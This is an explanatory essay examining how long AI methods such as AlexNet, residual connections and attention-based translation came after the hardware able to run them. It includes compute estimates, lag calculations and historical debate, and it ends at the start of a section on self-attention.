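# AI breakthroughs that came years after the computing power they needed

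## The claim that breakthroughs wait for computing power, and how to test it

The price of computing has fallen steeply as artificial intelligence (AI) has progressed, and one explanation for the progress is that new methods appear soon after computers become fast enough to run them. Many forecasters reason the same way about the future, predicting that an AI system will arrive in the year when enough computing power for it should be on sale. Some of the most important methods of recent years fit this explanation badly. Residual connections (2015), the transformer (2017), diffusion models (2015 to 2020) and AlphaFold 2 (2020), which predicts the shapes of proteins, could apparently have run on hardware that was already several years old when their inventors published them. The length and causes of those delays affect how well computer speeds can predict when the next advance will come.

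### Neural networks and the chips that train them

All four cases concern neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows, through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by adjustable numbers called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. The arithmetic runs in stages called layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. In the simplest kind of layer, every one of N incoming numbers affects every one of M outgoing numbers, which takes N × M parameters and about 2 × N × M operations. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which apply one small block of parameters at every position in the picture and so do a lot of arithmetic with few parameters.

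Training begins with more or less random parameters. The computer runs an example through the layers (the forward pass), measures how wrong the output is, and works back through the layers (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which lists how fast the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The computer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the procedure with new examples. This whole computation is called a training run. For most networks, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as much computation as using the finished network on it.

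Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs for a task. Its unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Older writing on AI gives speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. For a rough comparison, one instruction can count as one FLOP.

An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, each very quickly. Manufacturers first built graphics processing units, or GPUs, to draw the images in video games, and a GPU does hundreds or thousands of calculations at once. Training a neural network consists largely of doing the same calculation on many different numbers, so GPUs suit it well. Google designed its tensor processing unit, or TPU, specifically for neural-network arithmetic. Manufacturers quote a peak speed for each chip, but real programs reach only part of it because numbers take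 time to arrive from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs usually reach 30 to 50% of peak speed.

### Who holds the claim

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for the importance of computing power when few of his colleagues accepted it. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human visual system performs ten thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, on a million-pixel image every second. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec blamed a gap of this size for much of the field's disappointing progress, because researchers with weak machines had to look for shortcuts that might not exist. With more power, they could try rival schemes and use the results to improve them. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly,"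 comparing AI to early flight, in which a strong engine mattered more than refined wings.

His supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought existing computers might manage it if programmed well enough. He did allow that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase. He also pointed out that if speed were all that was missing, Moravec could demonstrate the brute-force solution right away by waiting for the answer. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should process one image fully in at most 160,000 seconds, about two days, and a newer model in 32,000. Any attempt to date a breakthrough by its hardware relies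 on the same exchange of time for speed.

Moravec returned to the subject two decades later with more data in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He wrote that AI performance tends to "improve at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". His evidence was a series of tasks that needed increasing amounts of computing power. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track complicated grey patches and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn new typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS.

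Moravec's claim is about the computing power that AI researchers had access to. By his account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew. Chess was the visible exception. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess projects for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years. This suggests that hardware held AI back, but Moravec chose the tasks after the fact, so a task that failed despite having enough computing power would probably have been left out.

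Moravec's claim that the typical machine's speed stayed flat for thirty years also fits poorly with a later analysis. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with little sign of the booms and busts in funding. Unlike Moravec, OpenAI measured the total arithmetic behind selected results, which also depends on how long researchers let a machine run. But doubling every two years for three decades multiplies compute by more than 30,000, and longer runs alone could hardly account for that. If both accounts are right, the well-known results came mostly from groups with much better machines than their colleagues had.

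Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but their methods eventually lost to ones that relied on large amounts of search or learning. His explanation was that researchers plan as though compute were constant, when far more becomes available within slightly more than the length of a project. His claim was only about the long run. He wrote that the old approach to speech recognition became a waste of time once massive computation was available and researchers had found a way to use it, which allows for a delay of any length between the two.

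Samuel Albanie, who worked on computer vision at Oxford and now works on testing AI systems, discussed this view in his December 2025 essay *Reflections on 2025*. He named it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and called Moravec's 1998 sentence one of the most consequential in the literature. Albanie recalled spending months on carefully designed networks until, in early 2021, a simple system with far more training compute beat them. He inferred from Moravec's sentence and the hardware due in the next few years that AI is not close to a plateau. The essay is one person's testimony and adds no new measurements, but it shows how people now use the claim as a reason to expect continued progress from planned chip purchases.

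### Three versions of the claim

These writers do not all commit themselves to the same thing, and at least three versions of the claim are in circulation.

- Compute fixes the date of a breakthrough. The method appears soon after its hardware becomes affordable, so the delay is always short.
- Compute fixes only the earliest possible date. Nobody can demonstrate a method before some machine can run it, but the method may arrive any number of years afterwards.
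- Compute predicts the overall pace of progress and leaves the single event open. Delays differ from case to case, but over many advances they average out.

A single well-established long delay refutes the idea that compute fixes the date of a breakthrough, at least as a general rule. The claim that compute sets the earliest possible date is much safer. It is close to true by definition, because every method needs some minimum amount of compute to work, but it still gives forecasters a bound. The claim that compute sets the pace of progress takes many cases to test, and it depends on how large the individual advances are. A few delays hardly change the total if progress consists of many small improvements, but a single delay can shift the whole curve by years if progress consists of a handful of large steps.

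Moravec's 1998 sentence, with its "tends to", is about pace, but his forecasts need a stronger claim. In the same essay he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s, and fully intelligent machines within a few decades as a natural consequence. His earlier forecasts had been different. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the mid-1970s he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he had changed this to twenty years, and in the 1980s he settled on 2020 or 2030. Over that time his estimate of the compute needed rose from one trillion operations per second to ten trillion and later a hundred trillion, but he attributed the early revisions to money, because nobody was going to pay for the machine. So when dating the arrival of sufficient computing power, the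 year someone could afford the hardware matters more than the year it first existed.

### How to date a breakthrough

The test that follows from this takes three steps. The first is to estimate the compute of the published training run:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

If a paper describes its network in enough detail, a reader can also count the training run's FLOP directly. This means multiplying the FLOP of one forward pass by three, to include the backward pass, then by the number of training examples and the number of times the run went through them. Epoch AI prefers this method when the information is available, because the share of peak is usually an assumption.

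The second step is to find the feasible date, the earliest year in which a given kind of group could have paid for that much compute. A reasonable budget convention allows a university group eight of the best consumer graphics cards of the day for a month, and a large company laboratory a thousand processors for a month. Eight cards cost about $4,000 in 2010. A thousand processors cost a few million dollars, about what OpenAI estimated for the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018. The time limit matters because a slow machine can finish almost any computation eventually. Moravec reports that in 1996 a theorem-proving program settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra after five weeks at 50 MIPS. On the 1-MIPS computers of the 1980s, the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few researchers would have started it.

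The last step is to subtract the feasible date from the date of publication. The difference is the lag.

### AlexNet as a worked example

The neural network AlexNet led most computer-vision researchers to adopt deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and it won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. They reported that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards.

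hgpu's *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011) lists the card's peak speed as 1,581 billion FLOP per second. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists 512 arithmetic units running at 1,544 million cycles per second. Each unit can complete one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed is 512 × 1.544 × 10^9 × 2 = 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which matches hgpu's figure.

Two cards running at full speed for five and a half days (475,200 seconds) would perform 2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 = 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The total is 4.5 × 10^17 at 30% of peak speed and 5.0 × 10^17 at the 33% that OpenAI assumes. The operations can also be counted directly. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and the forward pass for each image took 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition. Counting two operations per pair, and multiplying by three to cover the forward and backward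 passes, gives 4.9 × 10^17 (OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17). These counts are 31 to 32% of the full-speed total, close to the 33% that OpenAI assumes.

The date when enough computing power became available depends on the budget. For a budget of two graphics cards and about a week, the hardware was on sale by April 2010. Nvidia released the GTX 480 that spring at the same launch price as its successor, the GTX 580, and Vortez's *ASUS GTX580 1.5GB Review* puts the newer card's theoretical advantage at only 17%. Training AlexNet on two GTX 480s would therefore have taken 6.4 days. AlexNet appeared in late 2012, so the lag on this budget is about two and a half years.

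Under the more generous university budget of eight cards for a month, each card needs a peak of about 73 billion FLOP per second, less than a twentieth of the GTX 580's. The fastest cards in Nvidia's GeForce 8 series, on sale from November 2006, were several times faster than that, so the lag grows to six years. The large laboratory could have trained AlexNet even earlier, without GPUs. Moravec puts the machines available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. A thousand of them, running at the 17% of peak that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, would have needed 68 days. If speeds kept doubling every year, as he reports for the 1990s, the run would have fitted into a month by about 2000, twelve years before AlexNet.

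These dates account only for computing power. AlexNet also needed the ImageNet competition's training set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, which was first released in 2010.

Errors in the compute estimates also make the lags uncertain by years. OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three for runs since 2012 and within a factor of ten for older ones. Epoch AI gives a margin of a factor of three in either direction for its best-documented entries and a factor of 31 for those that rest mostly on guesses. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the pace Moravec gives for the decades after the Second World War, a factor of three amounts to about three years and a factor of ten to between six and seven. AlexNet's lag of two and a half years is therefore hard to tell from no lag, but an error of a factor of ten would not eliminate the twelve-year lag.

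Some methods needed so little compute that the uncertainty hardly matters. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the same analysis, lists influential results with modest training runs. One is the variational auto-encoder, a network from December 2013 that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. OpenAI puts its compute at less than 5 × 10^14 FLOP, a thousandth of AlexNet's. Eight of Moravec's 500-MIPS machines could have done that much arithmetic in about eight days in 1998. That lag of about fifteen years is very hard to reconcile with the view that compute determines when breakthroughs happen.

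### What the dating method can miss

Researchers usually try designs that fail before the run they publish, and the compute for all these attempts together, the development compute, can be many times that of the final run. Papers rarely report it. An exception is a 2016 experiment in which Google researchers had a program design and train 12,800 small networks to find a good one. On OpenAI's figures, each network took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP and the whole search 1.9 × 10^21. Dating the winning design by its own training run would underestimate the compute needed to find it by a factor of 12,800, or 27 years of hardware progress at a doubling every two years. Human researchers try far fewer designs. Eight GTX 580s running for a month could have trained AlexNet about twenty times, which leaves room for some failures but not for a broad search. A lag estimated from the published run alone is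 therefore best read as an upper limit.

A count of FLOP also leaves out memory. Moravec observed that computers had kept roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second throughout their history. Graphics cards had about a thousandth of that. The standard GTX 580 had 1.5 gigabytes for 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a version with 3 gigabytes and still had to split their network between two cards. The cards of 2006 held less than one gigabyte each, so a group using eight of them would have had to split the network into smaller pieces and constantly pass numbers between the cards.

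Using the hardware also required software. Nvidia released CUDA, its tools for running general calculations on graphics cards, in 2007, some months after the first cards that supported them. OpenAI notes that few machine-learning researchers used GPUs before 2012, and that software for training on many GPUs at once remained uncommon until 2014. Even after that, dividing the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns, so the thousand processors of the imaginary laboratory in 2000 would have been less than a thousand times as fast as one.

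Hindsight makes the old hardware look better than it was. Someone who repeats a method on an old machine already knows that it works and which settings to use. They can also use efficiency improvements discovered since. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that ShuffleNet, an image network, matched AlexNet's performance five years later and was 18 times as efficient to run once trained. A researcher in 2000 had none of this knowledge and would have had to commit a thousand machines for weeks to a single untried design, a request that a manager could reasonably have refused. Moravec wrote of the supercomputers of his time that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine for AI when physicists were waiting to use it.

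Finally, a method may run on a small machine but work too poorly there to be useful. The feasible date ought to depend on the enabling compute, the least with which a method works well enough for others to recognise it as an advance. The compute used in the published run is only a proxy for this. The enabling compute may be much smaller, if the published run used more than it needed. It may also be larger than the smallest run that works at all, because some ideas are scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage over older methods grows with the size of the training run. In Moravec's history of text-reading programs, the good programs at 10 MIPS relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters, and programs that learned the shapes from examples showed their advantage only after 100 MIPS. Someone could presumably have run a small learning program on a 10-MIPS computer of the late 1980s,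 but it would probably have performed worse than the hand-built ones, giving its author little reason to continue.

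## Residual connections, 2015

A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. The addition takes almost no compute, but it let researchers train networks of more than a hundred layers, when the best earlier image networks had 16 to 30. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the version that large language models now use. Their team at Microsoft Research won that year's ImageNet competition with it.

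### Why deeper networks got worse

AlexNet had eight layers in 2012, and the strongest networks of 2014 had about twenty. Accuracy had risen with depth, but when researchers added still more layers, it stopped improving and then fell. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

The very deep networks made more mistakes than shallower ones on their training examples as well as on new ones, so the problem lay in the training rather than in overfitting. Researchers usually suspect overfitting when a larger network does badly, but an overfitted network has learned its training examples too closely, so it makes few mistakes on them and does poorly on new ones.

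This result seems strange because a trained 18-layer network would give the same answers with 16 extra layers that pass on their input unchanged. The 34-layer network therefore has at least one setting of its parameters that is just as good, but the training procedure found neither that setting nor an equally good one.

To test their remedy, He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, and then the same networks with residual connections. The connections added no parameters, and the only extra arithmetic was the additions. The table gives the share of 50,000 other photographs for which each network's first choice of label was wrong.

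| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers made the plain network slightly less accurate and the residual network nearly three percentage points more accurate. The 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, and training it for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. The 18-layer plain and residual networks were almost equally accurate, though the residual network learned faster at first.

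The team repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. A plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20 layers, and a plain network of 110 layers got more than 60% of the pictures wrong. With residual connections, the error on new pictures fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 7.51% at 32, 7.17% at 44, 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110. The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. A network of 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its error on new pictures was 7.93%. The team attributed this to overfitting.

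A later check on simplified networks found a smaller contrast. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error measure by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in residual ones. Residual connections therefore reduced the degradation in those networks but did not eliminate it. The 44-layer plain network also had to learn in steps a tenth as large because it failed with larger ones, so some of its extra error after a fixed number of passes through the data may be due to slower learning.

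### What the added input does to the gradient

Write x for the list of numbers entering a group of two or three layers, F(x) for what those layers compute from it, and y for what the group passes on. A plain network has y = F(x). A residual network has

y = F(x) + x

so the layers only need to learn the difference, or residual, between the output that would be best and the input. If the best thing for a group to do is nothing, training can push its parameters towards zero, which should be easier than making several layers reproduce their input exactly.

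The addition also changes the backward pass. Suppose for simplicity that each layer handles a single number. In a plain network, the gradient at an early layer is the gradient at the last layer multiplied by the derivative F′ of every layer in between. If each derivative is 0.8, thirty layers multiply the gradient by 0.8^30, or about a thousandth, and the early layers hardly learn. The derivative of F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1, so a layer where F′(x) is close to zero passes the gradient back nearly unchanged.

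He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked this out for the whole network. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the numbers entering a late layer L equal those entering an early layer l plus the sum of everything the layers in between have added:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)) + … + F(x_(L−1))

Writing E for the error and S for the sum of the F terms, the gradient at the early layer is

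dE/dx_l = dE/dx_L × (1 + dS/dx_l)

The 1 carries the late layer's gradient directly to the early layer, without multiplying it by any parameters. The gradient could vanish only if the other term were −1, which is unlikely for every example in a batch at once.

The argument holds only if the factor on x is exactly 1. If each connection multiplied x by 0.5, the direct term after 54 groups would be 0.5^54, effectively zero. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. Halving x alone made training fail, and halving both x and F(x) raised the error from 6.61% to 12.35%.

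The derivation does not fully explain the degradation problem. The plain networks of 2015 included batch normalization, which rescales the numbers in each layer to keep them at a moderate size, and He and colleagues checked that the networks' gradients had healthy sizes. They therefore thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but left the reason for future work. The formula was also only approximate for the networks of 2015, which set negative numbers to zero after each addition. Putting that step and batch normalization before each layer's multiplications, inside F, lowered the error of a 164-layer network from 5.93% to 5.46%.

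### When the hardware was ready

The deepest residual network for ImageNet needed less computation than much shallower earlier networks. Kaiming He and colleagues count 11.3 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition to run its 152 layers on one photograph. The VGG networks, which did well in the 2014 competition, needed 15.3 billion with 16 layers and 19.6 billion with 19. The residual network needed fewer because its layers were narrower. A 34-layer network without residual connections came close to the 16-layer VGG network's error rate (28.54% against 28.07%) with 3.6 billion pairs, less than a quarter as many. Adding residual connections lowered its error rate to 25.03% with almost no extra computation.

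The ImageNet runs took up to 600,000 steps of 256 photographs each, or 154 million photographs counting repeats. By the method used for AlexNet, training the 34-layer network needed 3.6 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.54 × 10^8 = 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about seven times AlexNet's total. Training the 152-layer network needed 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP.

By the end of 2010, a university group with eight graphics cards could have trained either the 34-layer or the 152-layer network within a month. Running at a third of peak speed, eight GTX 480s, released in April 2010, would have trained the 34-layer network in 11 days, and eight GTX 580s would have trained the 152-layer one in 29. Cards a third as fast as the GTX 580 could also have trained the 34-layer network within a month, so the hardware was ready earlier, but the ImageNet competition's photographs came out only in 2010. The lag is therefore about five years. The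 large laboratory's thousand ordinary processors would have been fast enough around 2002, if the work had divided perfectly among them and the photographs had existed.

Memory makes the date for the 152-layer network less certain. The computer has to store every layer's output for the backward pass. The layer sizes in the published design add up to about 20 million numbers per photograph, or 82 megabytes. With 32 photographs on each of eight cards, each card needs 2.6 gigabytes, more than the standard GTX 580 had. The 34-layer network needs about 0.5 gigabytes by the same count, so it would have fitted. It also clearly showed the benefit of residual connections, so its training run is the better estimate of the computing power they needed.

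The CIFAR-10 networks needed far less computation. The 110-layer network takes 253 million multiply-add pairs per picture, and it was trained for 64,000 steps of 128 pictures, for a total of 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, a fortieth of AlexNet's. The team used two graphics cards, but a single GTX 580 running at a third of its peak speed could have finished in under seven hours. A card a tenth as fast would have needed less than three days, and the best cards of November 2006 were faster than that. Nvidia's programming tools followed in 2007 and the CIFAR-10 pictures in 2009, so the lag is six years from the pictures or eight from the tools. By Moravec's figures, eight ordinary computers could have trained the same network in a month by about 2001, given some other set of small pictures.

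Even the 1,202-layer network took only about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to train, less than a third of what the eight-layer AlexNet needed. All of these lags would remain even if the estimates were off by a factor of three.

### Earlier forms of the connection

Connections that skip layers are about as old as backpropagation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who popularised the method in 1986, already allowed them. Statistics textbooks of the 1990s described networks with a direct path from input to output. Such a path helps a shallow network, but each layer in between still feeds only the next one.

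A closer precursor came from recurrent networks, which read a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and apply the same layer at every step. Training one on a sequence of a thousand steps resembles training a network of a thousand layers, and the gradient can vanish in the same way. Sepp Hochreiter diagnosed the problem in his 1991 thesis and proposed units that multiply their value by exactly 1 when carrying it to the next step. *Five Months in Munich*, a Substack essay by akmaier, calls this insight foundational. Hochreiter and his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber built it into the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in the mid-1990s. An LSTM keeps a memory and adds to it at each step, which is the residual formula applied over time.

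Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, transferred the mechanism from time steps to layers in May 2015, seven months before the Microsoft paper. Each layer of a highway network computes

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

where H(x) is the layer's ordinary output and T(x) is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input with extra parameters. A gate at 0 copies the input, and a gate at 1 gives a plain layer. The group set the gates close to 0 at the start, so that an untrained network mostly copied. On a standard set of handwritten digits, plain networks became much harder to train between 10 and 100 layers, while highway networks trained well at every depth. In Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), *Training Very Deep Networks*, the fuller paper of that July, the 100-layer highway network reached a training error measure more than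 a hundred times lower than a plain network of similar size.

In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) claims priority and notes that the Microsoft paper has become the most cited scientific article of the century. He traces residual learning to his group's work of 1991 and regards the Microsoft design as a descendant of the highway network. The algebra partly supports him, since fixing the factors on both H(x) and x at 1 turns a highway layer into a residual one.

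He and colleagues described the highway work as concurrent with theirs. They objected that a closed gate shuts off the copied input and that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at more than a hundred layers. On CIFAR-10 the published highway networks did get worse with depth, from 7.54% error at 19 layers to 8.80% at 32, though the deeper one had only about half as many parameters. The 2016 ablation by He and colleagues is better evidence. They put highway-style gates into their 110-layer network and tried eleven starting values. The best gave an error of 8.70%, against 6.61% without gates, and training failed with starting values from 0 to −5. They were testing a rival to their own design, but they followed the highway group's guidelines for setting the gates.

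Schmidhuber has a strong claim to credit for the additive path itself, and the Microsoft team has a strong claim for the version without gates, which made great depth useful. For the question of compute, the timing matters more than the credit. Recurrent networks used the path before eight ordinary computers could have trained the CIFAR-10 networks, but no one made it work across a hundred layers until 2015.

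### What else was missing

Deep networks also needed two other techniques to keep their internal numbers at a workable size. The first was careful choice of the initial parameters. If every layer shrinks its numbers slightly, nothing useful reaches the end of a deep network, and if every layer enlarges them, they grow without limit. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out how large the random starting parameters should be to avoid both problems, and in February 2015 Kaiming He's team adapted the rule to networks that set negative numbers to zero. The second technique was batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google published the same month. It takes each number a layer produces, subtracts that number's average over the current batch of training examples, and divides by the standard deviation.

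"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" credits normalized initialization and normalization layers with letting networks of tens of layers start learning. Before that, a very deep network would have failed from the first step, so anyone who tried one would have had no reason to suspect a separate degradation problem. Residual connections may also have needed these techniques, because the 1 they add to each group's derivative keeps gradients from vanishing but not from growing. If F′ is 0.2 in each of thirty groups, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.2^30, or about 240.

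Highway networks are evidence that very deep networks did not strictly require batch normalization. Srivastava's group trained them at 100 layers with careful starting values and did not mention batch normalization. A gated layer takes a weighted average of its input and its ordinary output, which itself limits how much values grow between layers. Batch normalization was probably necessary only for the simpler form without gates, which appeared ten months after it. The timing of batch normalization is no easier to explain by hardware, since subtracting an average and dividing by a spread takes very little arithmetic.

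Another possibility is that nobody needed the connection earlier. At 18 layers it made almost no difference to accuracy, and before 2014 few people trained deeper networks for images. Extra depth also gained little in the highway group's experiment on handwritten digits, where networks of 50 and 100 layers did about as well as those of 10 and 20. Computers could have run that experiment years earlier. A 100-layer network of that size has about half a million parameters, so even a thousand passes through the 60,000 training digits would take about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which one 500-MIPS computer of 1998 could have done in four weeks. Trying 100 different training settings, as Srivastava and colleagues did, would have taken eight such machines most of a year, or a month by about 2002.

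Defenders of the compute explanation can best reply that computing power determined when training very deep networks became a problem worth solving, and that researchers then solved it quickly. The 16-layer VGG network takes twenty times as many operations per photograph as AlexNet. Researchers could run it only because graphics cards had improved, and the success of such larger networks persuaded them that depth was worth pursuing. They soon reached the limit of what they could easily train. In December 2014 Adriana Romero and colleagues reported that they could train thin networks of up to 19 layers only in two stages, with help from a shallower network trained beforehand. Gated and ungated solutions both appeared within a year.

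The account explains why people started looking in 2014, but the CIFAR-10 results show that they could have found the benefit earlier with little compute. Going from 20 to 56 layers cut the error from 8.75% to 6.97%, and the 56-layer network would have trained on one GTX 580 in just over three hours. A student in 2010 had the pictures, the card and the rule for initial parameters, but lacked batch normalization and any reason to expect that 56 layers would beat 20. Researchers later came to expect this because of ImageNet networks that took much more compute than the CIFAR-10 experiment needed.

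### Changes to the connection in 2025 and 2026

The formula then stayed in place for a decade. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote that the residual connection "has maintained its original form" through all the changes to F. Their team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, worked on hyper-connections, a design from 2024. It replaces the single running sum with several parallel ones, typically four, and the network learns how to mix them at each layer. The mixing improved results but caused the same trouble as the 0.5 factors in 2016, because its effects multiply through the layers. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the team found that the combined mixing amplified signals up to 3,000 times.

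Manifold-constrained hyper-connections solve this problem by requiring the mixing weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1 in every row and column. The average of the parallel sums then stays the same through any number of mixing steps, which restores the protection that adding x unchanged used to give. With four sums, the design adds 6.7% to training time. DeepSeek used it in the models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

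In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI changed how layers combine earlier outputs. In a standard residual network, every layer receives the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of 1. With attention residuals, each layer computes weights for the earlier outputs from their content, so it can draw heavily on some and ignore others. The team reported a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, meaning that a standard model would need 1.25 times the compute to match the loss (the measure of error in training) of a model using the design.

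Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, compared both designs with the standard connection and measured gains of 1.30 for DeepSeek's and 1.35 for Moonshot's. They report 1.58 for their own design, which they had reason to favour, but they had less at stake in the other two figures. At a doubling every two years, gains of 1.25 to 1.35 are worth eight to ten months of hardware progress. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents another developer's model that uses the Moonshot design. That design may still be far from its best form. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that its weights become nearly equal in deep layers, which brings them back towards the fixed sum they were meant to replace.

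Researchers have tried to enrich the residual connection since 2016. Xie and colleagues list these attempts and argue that the recent ones with wider sums destabilised training and required too much memory traffic. Large models need special engineering for the new designs. The Kimi Team had to combine layers into about eight blocks, because chips that share a large model would otherwise have to send one another the output of every earlier layer. A small model on a single chip avoids this problem because those outputs are already kept in memory for the backward pass. A university group could therefore have tried learned weights over earlier layers on small models soon after 2015. Based on the Kimi Team's figures, the improvement would have been equivalent to using about a quarter more compute.

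## The transformer, 2017

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of many items and computes the weights from the items themselves. Translation researchers added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent part, and the resulting system translated better than any earlier one after a much smaller training run. Similar versions of most of its parts had already been published, and graphics cards on sale in 2010 could have done the arithmetic.

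### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Recurrent networks process a sentence in order, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At step t the network computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, h_t, from the current token x_t and the previous state:

h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1))

An LSTM also carries a memory c, which keeps the gradient from vanishing:

c_t = k × c_(t−1) + w × n_t

h_t = s × tanh(c_t)

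Here n_t is new content that the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. The gates k, w and s, computed from the same two inputs, work like those of a highway network and set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the result to pass on. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The LSTM eases the gradient problem but is still slow. Since h_30 depends on h_29, which depends on h_28, a chip cannot start on the last token until it has finished all the others. A GPU can still process many sentences in parallel, but long sentences use more memory, so fewer fit at once.

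Google's engineers had to design their translation system around this constraint. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight LSTM layers to process the original sentence and eight to write the translation. The engineers put the layers on different GPUs so that a higher layer could start on the first tokens while the layer below was still working on later ones. A layer that also runs from right to left has to reach the start of the sentence before the next layer can begin, so only the bottom layer ran in both directions.

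### Attention in translation, 2014

The neural translation systems of early 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder processed the original sentence and compressed it into one list of numbers of fixed length, from which a decoder produced the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a single list was too small for long sentences. They kept the encoder's state h_j for every word j and gave the decoder a fresh weighted average of these states for each word i that it wrote:

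c_i = α_i1 × h_1 + α_i2 × h_2 + … + α_in × h_n

A small extra network scores how well each h_j matches the decoder's current state. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights α are positive and add up to 1.

The group measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the system without attention scored 17.82 on English-to-French translation. The system with attention scored 26.75, or 28.45 after longer training. A conventional system built from tables of phrases scored 33.30. On sentences that contained only words in the neural system's vocabulary, the system with attention scored 36.15 and the phrase-based system 35.63. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while the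 better attention system showed no decline even at 50 words.

Most of these training runs took about 110 hours on a single GPU, and the longest took 252 hours on an Nvidia Quadro K6000. That card's peak speed is about 5.2 trillion FLOP per second, 3.3 times that of AlexNet's GTX 580. Eight GTX 580s could have done the longest run in a little over four days if the work had split evenly among them, so attention in translation arrived about four years after the necessary computing power was available.

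### Self-attention, with a worked example

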